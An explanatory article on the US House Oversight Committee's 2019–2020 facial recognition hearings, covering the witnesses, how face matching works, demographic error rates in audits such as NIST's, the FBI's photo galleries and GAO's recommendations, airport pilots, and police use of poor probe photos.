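# The House Oversight Committee's Facial Recognition Hearings of 2019 and 2020

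## How the three hearings came about and who testified

The US House Committee on Oversight and Reform, the chief investigating committee of the House of Representatives, held three hearings on facial recognition, software that compares a face image with stored images to confirm or find out who a person is. The first, on 22 May 2019, dealt with civil rights and liberties; the second, on 4 June 2019, with government use; and the third, on 15 January 2020, with the companies that make, sell and use the technology. Elijah Cummings, a Democrat from Baltimore, chaired the first two. He died in October 2019, and Carolyn Maloney, a Democrat from New York, chaired the third.

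No federal law governed facial recognition, and cities were taking opposite approaches. San Francisco had banned its use by police and other city agencies eight days before the May hearing. According to a briefing memo from committee staff to members, *Hearing on "Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)"* (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, 2019), Detroit, Chicago and several other cities had acquired, or planned to use, systems that pick out faces on live video.

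### How a face search works

A police search begins with a probe photo, an image of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. The software locates the face and turns it into a template, a set of numbers that describes its features. It then compares that template with the template of every face in a gallery, the collection of stored images, and scores each pair for similarity. The operator can limit the results to pairs that score above a chosen threshold or to a fixed number of the highest scorers. Either way, the system returns a candidate list, ranked from most to least similar.

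At the June hearing, Kimberly Del Greco of the FBI described such lists and stressed that the bureau treats the faces on them as leads, not as positive identifications (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, *Facial Recognition Technology*, 2019). This caution is justified because a list of fixed length is filled even when the person in the probe photo is not in the gallery.

A search of this kind is called identification, or one-to-many matching. Verification, or one-to-one matching, only checks whether two images show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Facial analysis software estimates a trait, such as gender or age, from a single image without identifying the person. Brenda Leong, a privacy lawyer, explained this distinction to members in January (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*, 2020). The Information Technology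 and Innovation Foundation, or ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank, had already made it in a letter for the May hearing record.

People at the hearings often overlooked the difference between matching faces and guessing traits such as gender. In their May memo, committee staff classed facial recognition as a form of facial analysis, and one May witness described errors in guessing women's gender as facial recognition errors. A program can guess gender badly and still match faces well, so an error rate for one task does not apply to the other.

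Thresholds also caused confusion. Suppose a system scores the likeness of two photos from 0 to 100, and a tester gives it ten pairs. Five pairs show the same person twice and score 95, 91, 88, 83 and 76. The other five show two different people and score 84, 79, 70, 62 and 55.

| Threshold | Same person, but no match reported (false negatives) | Different people, but match reported (false positives) |
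|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 80 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 75 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Lowering the threshold finds more true matches but also accepts more false ones. No threshold eliminates both missed and false matches here, because the scores of true and false matches overlap. A better algorithm would separate them further. Each score is a position on the maker's own scale, so a score of 80 does not mean the match has an 80 percent chance of being right.

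Which error matters more depends on the use. On a phone, a false negative delays the owner by a few seconds, while a false positive lets a stranger in. In a police search, a false positive can lead officers to suspect an innocent person, and the danger grows with the number of stored faces because each one adds another chance of a wrong match.

### From the FBI's galleries to the Baltimore protests

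The committee became interested in facial recognition through the FBI's use of it. In May 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FBI had published legally required privacy documents late and had tested the accuracy of its face searches too narrowly. Three years later, the FBI had still not fully carried out six of GAO's priority recommendations.

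On 22 March 2017 the committee, then with a Republican majority, held a hearing on police use of facial recognition. Jason Chaffetz of Utah chaired it, and Cummings was the senior Democrat. Chaffetz made the case against the FBI in his opening statement (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Law Enforcement's Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, 2018). Eighteen states had agreed to search their own photo collections, including driver's licence photos, at the FBI's request. About 80 percent of the photos available to the bureau came from non-criminal sources such as licences and passports. In an FBI test before the system's launch, roughly one search in seven returned a list containing only innocent people, even though the right person was in the gallery. Chaffetz asked whether the government should hold images of everyone's face or only those of known criminals.

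Cummings referred back to the 2017 hearing in 2019, telling members that the state agreements had put more than half of American adults in facial recognition databases. The estimate predated the 2017 hearing. Committee staff attributed a figure of one in two adults to an October 2016 Georgetown University report. That figure covered databases that police could search, a wider group than the databases of the FBI's partners.

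After the 2017 hearing, Chaffetz and Cummings wrote to the mayors of ten cities, including Baltimore, to ask for their policies on facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *House committee requests facial recognition details from 10 cities*. When Cummings opened the May 2019 hearing, he spoke about Freddie Gray, a 25-year-old Black man who had died in police custody in Baltimore in April 2015, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). Cummings had walked the city's streets with religious leaders and residents, both to protest and to call for peace. He said they later learned that police had used facial recognition to "find and arrest protestors". He thought it likely that police had scanned, identified and monitored him and others who were simply exercising their constitutional rights.

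His evidence was a case study by Geofeedia, a Chicago company whose software collected public social media posts and sorted them by place. Cagle (2016), in *Facebook, Instagram, and Twitter Provided Data Access for a Surveillance Product*, reported that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained the study through records requests to 63 California law enforcement agencies. Geofeedia had sent it to police in Glendale. The study concerned the police of Baltimore County, which surrounds the city of Baltimore. Babcock (2016), in *Police worked with social media company to track protestors during unrest*, reported that the county force had renewed its contract with Geofeedia a week before the protests and was one of several forces that came into the city to help. Geofeedia offered to draw perimeters on a map around key places and forward posts from inside them to a county detective sergeant.

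According to the case study's one sentence on facial recognition, quoted by Baltimore Fishbowl, police were able "in some cases" to run social media photos through the technology, "discover rioters with outstanding warrants and arrest them directly from the crowd".

This is much narrower than what Cummings told the committee. Geofeedia described searching photos that people had posted online for people wanted on warrants, not using cameras to scan a march. A marcher would have been included in such a search only if he appeared in a photo that police chose to run, so the case study does not show that police searched for Cummings's face, let alone identified him. He came closer to the text at the end of the hearing, when he read the sentence aloud and said that police "may have used" the technology on personal photos. Even then he left out "in some cases" and spoke of Gray's "shooting", though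 nobody had shot Gray.

The narrower claim also needs care because it comes from sales material. In CBS News' *ACLU*, David Rocah of the ACLU began his reaction with "If that's true", and Baltimore police declined to comment. In MuckRock's *Facial Recognition Systems (Baltimore Police Department)*, the department answered a records request by saying that its homeland security and computer sections knew of no recognition software that the department owned or leased. It pointed to a system run by the state.

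That state system makes Geofeedia's claim plausible. The ACLU of Maryland noted in October 2016 that police throughout Maryland could search more than 7 million licence and identity card photos and more than 3 million mug shots, and that the system had been running for five years. Police therefore already had it in April 2015. Geofeedia's sentence does not show how often they used it on the protesters, if they did, or how many arrests followed.

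People told the story with more certainty as they repeated it, and its details changed. In her written testimony for the ACLU, Guliani (2019) kept the word "reportedly". Clare Garvie of Georgetown told the committee without that qualification that Baltimore County police had used face recognition on the protests. By January another witness had attributed the scanning to the city's own police force, in testimony that Congressional Dish (2020) reproduced. Roll Call's *Bipartisan thumbs down to facial recognition technology* described police scanning the faces of protesters who filled the streets, and incorrectly gave the year as 2016.

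### What the committee could do

Cummings wanted the committee to survey the technology broadly in May and look more closely at government use in June. The subcommittees would then examine federal agencies, state and local use, and private companies in detail. He aimed for concrete recommendations, "legislative or otherwise", that would keep the technology's benefits and guard against abuse. He argued that his committee suited the task because its jurisdiction covered federal agencies, state and local bodies, and the private sector.

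The committee's jurisdiction allowed it to investigate, but it could not make law on its own. It could call witnesses, question them under oath and demand documents. It could also draft and approve a bill, but the House and Senate would then have to pass it, and the president would have to sign it or Congress override a veto. Other House committees also have jurisdiction over much of the subject. The Judiciary Committee, for instance, handles criminal procedure. Jim Jordan of Ohio, the committee's senior Republican, seemed to have these limits in mind in January. He proposed starting with the federal government's own purchase and use of the technology, which the committee plainly oversaw and about which he said Congress lacked even basic information.

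Jordan agreed with the Democrats on this issue, which was unusual on a committee that fought over most things. He objected most to unelected officials giving the FBI access to state driver's licence photos without a vote in any legislature.

### The witnesses

All five May witnesses wanted rules but differed mainly over whether police should stop using the technology in the meantime. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which tests commercial systems for bias. She asked for a moratorium on police use until research showed the technology was mature. Garvie, who had studied police practice through public records requests at Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology, also favoured a moratorium, as did Neema Singh Guliani, a senior legislative counsel at the ACLU.

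Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at the University of the District of Columbia, proposed a more graded scheme. He would have barred police from scanning people they had no individual reason to suspect, and allowed targeted searches under a standard somewhat stricter than probable cause, the usual test for a warrant. He too wanted a pause if Congress was not going to regulate.

Cedric Alexander had worked in policing for 40 years and was a former president of the National Organization of Black Law Enforcement Executives. He resisted a complete halt and blamed many of the problems on poor training and a lack of standards. After Cummings pressed him on this twice, Alexander allowed that some pause might be necessary if the harms were as serious as the others had described, though he still wanted to hear about the benefits first.

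Members spent much of that day on the FBI, but nobody from the bureau testified because Cummings had put off the law enforcement witnesses until June. As a result, when Jordan asked whether the tax authorities could access the bureau's data, Guliani could only say that she did not know.

The witnesses at the June hearing were all federal officials. Del Greco, a deputy assistant director in the FBI division that runs its biometric systems, defended face searches as a tool for producing leads under strict policies. Gretta Goodwin, a director at GAO, presented the auditors' criticisms and the status of their recommendations. Charles Romine ran the information technology laboratory of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that tests face recognition algorithms, and he spoke only about measurement and standards. Austin Gould represented the Transportation Security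 Administration, which screens airline passengers and had begun trials of facial recognition at airports. Del Greco and Romine had also testified in 2017.

Maloney chaired the committee when it met again in January. She continued Cummings's cooperation with Jordan, who recalled "our late chairman" and the Baltimore protests in his opening statement. But Maloney started with the failings of commercial products, which she called "not ready for primetime", while Jordan said the urgent task was to rein in the government and he did not want to hamper private companies.

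The January panel was more divided than the one in May. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University who had worked at Google for over a decade, wanted lawmakers to halt government and business use of facial recognition in sensitive areas. Leong, of the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, wanted companies to obtain express consent before enrolling anyone, with few exceptions. Daniel Castro of ITIF opposed bans and moratoriums and preferred a national privacy law, performance standards for federal purchases and a warrant requirement for tracking people's movements. Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, a trade group, also opposed moratoriums. Romine returned with a large new NIST study of how error rates differ between demographic groups.

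No serving state or local police officer testified at any of the three hearings, though Detroit's police chief, James Craig, supplied a written statement in January. No developer of the technology appeared on its own behalf either. Parker, whose association included many leading developers, asked the committee to include them in its discussions. Amazon's absence was the most conspicuous. Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, had told the committee in May that his office had met the company's representatives nine times, and in January Whittaker criticised Amazon for not submitting its algorithm to NIST. Without developers at the hearings, members could not question them under oath about how they had trained their systems, what thresholds they recommended to police or which agencies they had sold to.

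## Accuracy tests: error rates by race, sex and age

Members who said that facial recognition fails more often on women and people of colour were relying on tests of different tasks. Buolamwini had measured how accurately software classifies faces by gender. The ACLU had compared photos of members of Congress with mug shots. NIST had measured how accurately software matches faces, using millions of them, but did not publish its results until December 2019, after two of the three hearings.

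### Guessing gender: Buolamwini's audits

Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published the first audit, *Gender Shades*, in 2018. The photo sets that researchers commonly used to test such software included few dark-skinned women, so they built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They labelled each face as darker or lighter using a dermatological skin-type scale, then ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classified faces as male or female. Each service misclassified at most 1 percent of the lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's service misclassified about 21 percent of the darker-skinned women, and the other two misclassified about 35 percent.

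Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. Amazon's service made no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified about 31 percent of darker-skinned women. The companies from the first audit had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 2 percent at Microsoft, 4 percent at Megvii and 17 percent at IBM. Engineers could evidently shrink the gap quickly, although companies that knew the test photos might also have tuned their software to them.

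In her opening statement in May, Buolamwini combined the results of the two audits. She said that IBM, Microsoft and Amazon had error rates of no more than 1 percent for lighter-skinned men and, in the worst case, over 30 percent for darker-skinned women. Both figures are right, but she did not mention that Microsoft's rate for darker-skinned women had never reached 30 percent and had since dropped sharply.

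Neither audit tested matching. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, the NIST study of differences between demographic groups, that people had widely cited two studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition, though neither study had examined it.

Buolamwini's anecdotes had the same limit. Amazon's software had labelled Oprah Winfrey male, an error in classifying gender. Some programs had not detected Buolamwini's own face until she put on a white mask, but detection is the step before any matching. She also cited a Brown University student wrongly named as a suspect in the Sri Lanka Easter bombings. That case did concern identity, but an error rate can't be calculated from a single case.

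Her criticism of test data also applies to matching. She told the committee that one NIST photo set was 75 percent male and 80 percent lighter-skinned, and called it a "pale male data set." If darker-skinned women make up 5 percent of a test, and software fails on 30 percent of them but only 1 percent of everyone else, the overall error rate is about 2.5 percent. A buyer who sees only that number can't tell that the software fails far more often on darker-skinned women. She asked NIST to publish the make-up of its test sets.

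Amazon disputed the 2019 audit. Matt Wood, an executive in its cloud business, objected that the audit had tested facial analysis rather than facial recognition, and had used an outdated version of Rekognition, Amazon's service for both. He was right about the first point, and NIST later said much the same. But Amazon also sold the gender feature that the audit tested, so it was fair to test it, and a later update was not evidence that the earlier version had worked.

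### The ACLU's search for members of Congress

In July 2018 the ACLU tested identification by loading 25,000 public mug shots into Rekognition and searching them with photos of all 535 members of the House and Senate. It left the threshold at 80 percent, Amazon's default. The software matched 28 members to mug shots of other people. When Maloney put the result into the January record of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, she named three committee members among the 28: Gomez, William Lacy Clay and Mark DeSaulnier.

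Rekognition's error rate in this test was tiny by one measure and alarming by another:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between a member and a mug shot | 535 × 25,000 | about 13.4 million |
| False matches per comparison | 28 ÷ 13.4 million | about 2 in a million |
| Members falsely matched | 28 ÷ 535 | about 5 percent |

The calculation counts one false match for each member flagged. Each member went through 25,000 comparisons, so even a very low error rate per comparison produced a false match for one member in 19. If the gallery were ten times as large, with the same threshold and error rate per comparison, about four people in ten would match at least one stranger.

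Amazon replied that the ACLU had chosen the wrong threshold. It said 80 percent suited photos of everyday objects, such as chairs, but police should use 95 percent, a figure it later raised to 99. Wood reported that Amazon had searched for members of Congress in a collection of more than 850,000 faces at 99 percent and found no false matches. That is plausible at so high a threshold, but Amazon did not say how many true matches the system would miss.

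In January, Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican, said the threshold "was brought down to 80 percent" when the software matched Gomez, and that many false positives were bound to follow. Nobody had lowered it, because 80 percent was the default, and a police department that bought the service would have had the same setting unless it changed it.

The ACLU's test is weaker evidence about race than some members supposed. Gomez told the committee he had no doubt that his skin colour explained his match. The ACLU had reported that people of colour made up about 39 percent of the false matches but only about 20 percent of Congress. That difference is suggestive, but it rests on 11 people, and the makeup of the gallery of mug shots also matters. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a guide to the agency's current results, points out that a group with more faces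 in the gallery has more chances of a false match. If Black and Hispanic people were overrepresented among the mug shots, members from those groups would have drawn more false matches even from an algorithm that treated every group alike.

An independent test of Rekognition could have settled much of this. Amazon had not given NIST an algorithm, saying that Rekognition ran as a cloud service and did not fit a programme that tested self-contained software from developers. NIST's large study therefore did not cover Rekognition and cannot confirm or refute the ACLU's findings about it.

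### NIST's study of December 2019

Grother and his colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers, mostly companies, on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The photos came from four US government collections: mug shots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. The mug shot records included race, but the other collections had only country of birth. For those, the researchers used 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable stand-in for race.

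They kept false positives and false negatives apart, and the two behaved very differently. The table gives the main results for verification.

| | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Usual gap between groups | 10 to more than 100 times | less than 3 times |
| Immigration application photos | Highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia; lowest for Eastern Europe | Very low, with gaps hard to measure |
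| US mug shots | Highest for American Indians; raised for African Americans and Asians | Higher for Asians and American Indians; lowest for Black people |
| Sex | 2 to 5 times higher for women | Often higher for women, with many exceptions |
| Age | Higher for children and the elderly | Often higher for younger people, with many exceptions |

A modest shift in one group's scores can produce a gap in false matches close to a hundredfold, without a complete breakdown for that group. Suppose the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve and the operator sets the threshold four standard deviations above the average. About 3 pairs in 100,000 will then pass as matches. If another group's scores run one standard deviation higher, about 135 pairs in 100,000 will pass, some 43 times as many. Nearly all systems apply one threshold to everyone because they cannot adjust it for the person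 in the photo.

Higher scores also mean fewer missed matches, which helps to explain why Black people in the mug shots had raised false positive rates but the lowest false negative rates of any group. Grother and colleagues warned that the low miss rate might have nothing to do with race, because ageing causes misses and the time between mug shots could differ between groups. Photo quality also mattered. In the poorer border photos, misses were more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean.

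Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. The researchers took this as a sign that the faces used to train an algorithm affect its error rates. However, they had not examined any developer's training data, and they said they had not analysed causes or measured skin tone.

Results were more mixed for identification, the task at the centre of the police debate. The gaps seen in verification usually appeared in searches of a gallery as well, but some developers, including the French company Idemia and the Japanese company NEC, had submitted highly accurate search algorithms whose false positive gaps were too small to detect. NEC's entry was by many measures the most accurate NIST had tested. NIST expected more accurate algorithms to have smaller gaps because they make fewer errors overall. However, an accurate algorithm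 could still have false positive gaps, because developers competing in NIST's tests had mainly tried to reduce false negatives.

Many police searches use no threshold and return a fixed number of candidates, so the false positive rate for people who are not in the gallery is 100 percent in every group. NIST concluded that differences between groups in the software's false positive rate do not matter in such a search. The outcome depends on the people who review the candidates, and NIST cited evidence that reviewers often judge unfamiliar faces poorly and that their accuracy varies with race and sex.

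In the study, NIST tested prototype algorithms, which developers might never have sold in that form, and used no images from the internet or surveillance video. It chose not to average its results across algorithms, because an agency normally runs only one and needs to know how that one behaves.

### How witnesses used the numbers

The NIST study was less than a month old at the January hearing, and witnesses drew opposite conclusions from it. Whittaker spoke of systems "100 times less accurate" for some groups. The study's figure of 100 describes false positives, for some algorithms and some pairs of countries. If an algorithm wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 pairs of photos of different people in one group and 1 in 1,000 in another, it makes the error 100 times as often in the second group but still correctly rejects 99.9 percent of that group's pairs. "Up to 100 times as many false matches,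 with some algorithms" would have been accurate. She also did not mention that the gaps in false negatives were smaller, or that some search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives.

Parker answered that only 4 of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1 percent for any group. His employer, the Security Industry Association (2020), argued the following month that the study confirmed the technology worked far better across groups than widely reported. The argument had some merit, since much of that reporting relied on tests of software that guesses gender. But 1 percent is a very lax standard for matching faces. Apple says a stranger's chance of unlocking someone's phone with Face ID is about one in a million. In the ACLU's test, Rekognition's rate was nearly 5,000 times lower than Parker's 1 percent, and it still wrongly matched 28 members of Congress. An algorithm could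 also wrongly match one group 100 times as often as another while keeping both rates under 1 percent.

NIST later addressed this objection directly. Rates that look too small to worry about, it explained, add up when a system compares the probe photo with every stored face. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* sets out the model behind this. In the agency's own example, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The algorithm wrongly matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and never confuses a woman with a man. A search for a woman who is not in the gallery then has roughly a 20 percent chance of a false match:

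20,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2

For a man the chance is 0.8 percent:

80,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.008

Women make up a fifth of the gallery but still draw 25 times as many false matches per search as men. Both error rates are far below 1 percent. The model does not apply to every product, because some search algorithms adjust their scores to the gallery or skip most of the comparisons. NIST says those algorithms need separate tests.

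In June, Romine had given members an accuracy figure of 99.7 percent and said he believed it concerned false negatives. If so, the software would find 997 of every 1,000 people whose photos were on file. An innocent person's risk, however, depends on how often the software returns the wrong face, especially when the real culprit is not on file.

### Where NIST's results stand now

False positives still occur, though some developers have made real progress in reducing them. Meadows had predicted in January 2020 that they would disappear "within months". NIST still tests algorithms as developers submit them, and has renamed the programme the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation.

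NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with tables last updated in March 2025, reports false match rates in verification for 50 groups defined by region of birth, age and sex. The agency compares high-quality portraits of people from the same group, which is a harder test than comparing random pairs because such people look more alike. It sets each algorithm's threshold to allow about 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons overall. In an example from its guide to the search results, which it updated in December 2025, one algorithm wrongly matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 in about 1 in 16,000 comparisons. The rate for Nigerian women over 65 was about 1 in 72, which is more than 200 times as high and also higher than Parker's 1 percent.

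NIST now also publishes search results by group. It uses high-quality application photos to search a gallery of about 728,000 border-crossing images of some 350,000 people from Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia and East Asia. It sets the threshold so that 2 in 1,000 searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery return a false match. One algorithm's rate for East Asian women was about 200 times that for Eastern European women, or roughly 400 in 1,000 searches. Part of the difference arises because the gallery contains more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, but after adjusting for that, the rate was still roughly 60 times as high. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

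NIST is also more willing to explain the gaps than it was in 2019. It now attributes the gaps in false positives to developers who do not use diverse faces in training or train their algorithms to equalise error rates. Critics have faulted its tests for using much better photos than those used in practice. NIST replies that poor photos do cause missed matches, but that the false positive gaps appear even in good portraits. It advises buyers to learn how their own algorithm behaves and to set the threshold for the group with the most false positives.

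Overall accuracy has improved a great deal. In *Face Recognition*, a June talk, Grother (2026) described adding his own 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people and searching it with ten algorithms, which found him from photos taken years later, including one in full profile. He said a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed every time if the person is in the gallery, the stored photo is not too old and the image is sound, but he still listed demographics among the caveats. His claim covers only searches for people who are on file, so it does not rule out the software mistaking one person for another.

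## Facial recognition in use: the FBI, airports and local police

Unlike laboratory testers, police looking for an unknown person don't know which matches are right, so the committee had to judge real searches from agency policies, audits and individual cases. It heard most about the FBI, because GAO had audited the bureau. Its information about local police came mainly from public records requests and criminal cases.

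### The FBI's two kinds of search

The FBI runs the Next Generation Identification-Interstate Photo System (NGI-IPS), a gallery of mug shots that authorised police can search. An officer submits a probe photo from a criminal investigation, and the system returns 2 to 50 candidates, with a default of 20. The officer's own agency then compares the faces and decides whether to investigate any of the candidates. Under the limits listed in *Statement of Kimberly J. Del Greco* (2019), police may not act on the search alone or submit photos they obtained in violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech, or the Fourth, which bars unreasonable searches.

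A separate FBI unit, FACE Services (Facial Analysis, Comparison and Evaluation), runs searches for the bureau's own agents. It can search NGI-IPS and photo collections at the State and Defense departments, including passport and visa photos. It can also ask 21 states to search their collections, which are mostly driver's licence photos, and send back a list of candidates. An FBI specialist reviews the list and gives the agent at most two photos, or none if no face is a likely match. The agent makes the final decision after further investigation.

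FBI agents can request a face search during an investigation or an "assessment", an earlier stage of inquiry. A full investigation needs a factual basis and a preliminary one needs an allegation or information, but agents may open an assessment simply to detect or prevent federal crimes or security threats. When Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, asked whether the FBI ever obtained a warrant for a face search, Del Greco did not cite a case.

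Del Greco also wrote that trained FBI examiners review the results of every search. That is consistent with how FACE Services works, but by her own account local police review the lists from NGI-IPS. The FBI did not require training for users of that system until early 2018, more than six years after its pilot began.

### 36 million photos or 641 million

Maloney told Del Greco that the FBI's database held more than 600 million photos, mostly of people never convicted of a crime. Del Greco replied that it contained only mug shots and no "innocent people". Goodwin's figures later in the hearing showed that the two were talking about different collections.

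| Number of photos | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 36 million | Mug shots in the FBI's own gallery |
| 21 million | Civil photos in a separate part of the FBI's system |
| 641 million | All collections that FACE Services could search or ask a partner to search, April 2019 |
| 411 million | The same total in December 2015, when 16 states took part |

The last figure, which Rashida Tlaib of Michigan quoted alongside the newer one, comes from GAO's *FBI Face Recognition Technology* (2016). Goodwin pointed out in *Face Recognition Technology* (2019) that the 641 million are photos, not people. One person can appear several times, which is how the total could be nearly twice the US population.

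Maloney was wrong about the FBI's own gallery, but Del Greco was also mistaken in suggesting that it held no innocent people, since a mug shot records an arrest rather than a conviction. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican and former police officer who defended the technology, put the conviction rate for arrests in 2017 at about 59 percent.

Del Greco also insisted that the FBI had no "direct access" to licence photos, because the states ran the searches. Under this arrangement, the FBI does not hold a copy of each state's collection, and a state can withdraw. But the states still compare drivers' faces at the FBI's request.

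### Who agreed to share driver's licence photos

Cummings asked whether elected officials had approved the state agreements. Del Greco said an elected official had signed only in Illinois, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform. Elsewhere, the FBI had dealt with other state representatives and relied on existing state laws. She agreed with Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, that those laws predated the use of facial recognition. When he asked whether the FBI could search Kentucky's licence photos, she first said no, then corrected herself.

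The FBI based its legal argument on the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that restricts the release of licence records but lets states give them to law enforcement for official work. Del Greco said the bureau's lawyers had reviewed every agreement since 2017. Cummings objected that the legislators had not anticipated this use. States had generally adopted face matching to stop people from obtaining licences under false names, and drivers had not agreed to take part in criminal searches.

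Guliani told members in May that Vermont's attorney general had suspended the FBI's searches there because they broke state law. Del Greco was asked about the suspension two weeks later and did not know of it.

### GAO's six recommendations

GAO made six recommendations in May 2016, and five remained open at the June hearing. GAO eventually marked all six as implemented, based on evidence from as late as July 2020. The updates to its *FACE Recognition Technology* (2016) describe that evidence.

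| What GAO recommended | What it accepted |
|---|---|
| Find out why privacy impact assessments were late and fix the process | A 30-day limit on Justice Department reviews; the department approved 19 FBI assessments in a year, up from 5 |
| Do the same for public notices about record systems | The same limit; the department published four FBI notices in about seven months, up from one in the previous year |
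| Audit whether searches follow FBI policy | Audits of police users and FACE Services that found no significant violations; GAO closed this item before the June hearing |
| Test NGI-IPS at every list size and report false positives | A 2017 test that the system passed at sizes from 2 to 50, but which did not specifically measure false matches |
| Review accuracy in actual use every year | Repeat searches in January and April 2020 that gave consistent results, plus yearly requests for users' comments |
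| Check the accuracy of partners' systems | A survey that 13 of 21 states answered; the FBI said none of the answers raised concerns |

Agencies use a privacy impact assessment to examine the risks of a system that handles personal data, and they publish a system of records notice to tell the public that the system exists and whose records it holds. FACE Services began work in August 2011, but the Justice Department did not approve its assessment until May 2015. The NGI-IPS pilot began in December 2011 and ran more than 20,000 searches, yet the department approved an updated assessment only in September 2015 and published the notice in May 2016.

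Del Greco told members that the FBI had published both kinds of document and that the Justice Department disagreed with GAO's reading of the law. The documents did exist. When William Lacy Clay of Missouri suggested that they were still not public, Goodwin answered "That is correct", which contradicted her own written testimony. GAO's complaint was that the public had gone years without them.

The accuracy dispute was harder to settle. When a person's photo was in the gallery, the FBI required NGI-IPS to find it at least 85 percent of the time. The system narrowly passed the pre-launch test that Chaffetz cited in 2017, but the FBI had tested only lists of 50 candidates, using a gallery of 926,000 photos. The test didn't show how well the system worked with shorter lists, which can leave out the right person, or with the real gallery of about 30 million photos, which would contain more lookalikes.

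Del Greco said the FBI had since tested every list size. Goodwin said GAO would not close the recommendation until it had seen the results. The test dated from December 2017, but the FBI gave GAO the information only in June 2019.

She also cited a new algorithm's accuracy of 99.12 percent, the rate at which it ranked the right person first in a NIST test. It ranked the person somewhere in the top 50 in 99.72 percent of searches. These figures did not apply to the searches police were then running, because the FBI did not expect to put the algorithm into service until late 2019. They also did not measure what happened when the person was not in the gallery.

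The Justice Department argued that NGI-IPS could not produce false positives because it offered leads rather than identifications. Goodwin rejected this, citing NIST's position that an accuracy test needs both the detection rate and the false positive rate. The department was partly right, since a list of fixed length nearly always includes wrong faces. The useful measure would have been how often reviewers chose a wrong face, but none of the evidence GAO accepted included it.

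GAO also closed its other recommendations after steps that fell short of its original requests. Repeating a search and getting the same result shows that a system is consistent, but it could be consistently wrong. The partner survey relied on agencies to describe their own systems, and eight states did not answer. In GAO's paraphrase, the Justice Department had argued that outside databases were worth searching "regardless of their level of accuracy" because FBI staff reviewed the results. But staff reviewing those results could not identify a suspect whom the system had failed to include.

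### What the searches achieved

Maloney asked how many searches had led to arrests and convictions. Del Greco did not know, and said the FBI had no database that tracked the program's benefits and harms. Police made 152,565 search requests to NGI-IPS between October 2016 and April 2019. FACE Services had received 153,636 probe photos since 2011 and run 390,186 searches with them.

Del Greco said she knew of no misidentifications or arrests of innocent people, and that users had reported no problems. This was weak evidence without a record of outcomes. GAO had already rejected a similar argument from the FBI, which had sent users an information paper about accuracy, received no formal responses and treated the silence as a review.

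She did cite three successes: helping to capture a terrorist in Boston, finding a paedophile who had evaded police for 20 years, and identifying a homicide suspect on the FBI's Ten Most Wanted list. In testimony, Goodwin also mentioned an August 2017 arrest of someone on that list. These cases make it plausible that face searches help with serious crimes, but they do not show how much the searches added to other evidence or how many searches produced no useful lead.

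Del Greco, who could speak only for her own division, denied that the FBI gathered photos from social media. When Jody Hice, a Georgia Republican, produced purchase records for SocioSpyder, software that collects social media users' data, Del Greco said she would have to ask other parts of the bureau. The records did not show that anyone had used the software for facial recognition.

### Airport pilots

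The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was running at least three facial recognition pilots, according to The Register (2019). Gould described the one at Atlanta's international terminal, where cameras at the checkpoint and bag drop compared travellers with photos held by Customs and Border Protection (CBP). For domestic passengers, TSA planned instead a one-to-one check of the traveller's face against the photo on an identity document, which it had not yet tested. Gould was describing two systems, though Mark Meadows thought he had contradicted himself.

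Passengers could decline facial recognition and show their documents to an officer instead. Katie Hill, a California Democrat, cited press figures of about 25,000 passengers a week in Atlanta, 2 percent of whom opted out. Even at 99 percent accuracy, she said, the system would misidentify hundreds of people a week (1 percent of 25,000 is 250). But a failed match at a checkpoint would normally lead to a manual document check, a much smaller harm than becoming a suspect.

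Officers told passengers they could refuse facial recognition, and airports posted signs, but the signs were not in multiple languages and TSA did not count how many people refused. Gould said TSA's authority came from a 2001 law that requires it to identify passengers. Meadows replied that Congress had never envisioned this use and urged the agency to stop until it had established its authority.

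### What police put into a search

Garvie published a report, *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, six days before the May hearing. It used police records to examine the quality of probe photos, a problem that accuracy tests largely miss.

In April 2017, a security camera in New York recorded a man apparently stealing beer from a pharmacy. The image was blurred and partly obscured, and searching with it found nothing useful. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so police searched with a photo of Harrelson instead. They picked a man from the candidate list, and officers later arrested him for petty theft. The search could at best find people who looked like Harrelson, and the detective was only guessing that the suspect was one of them.

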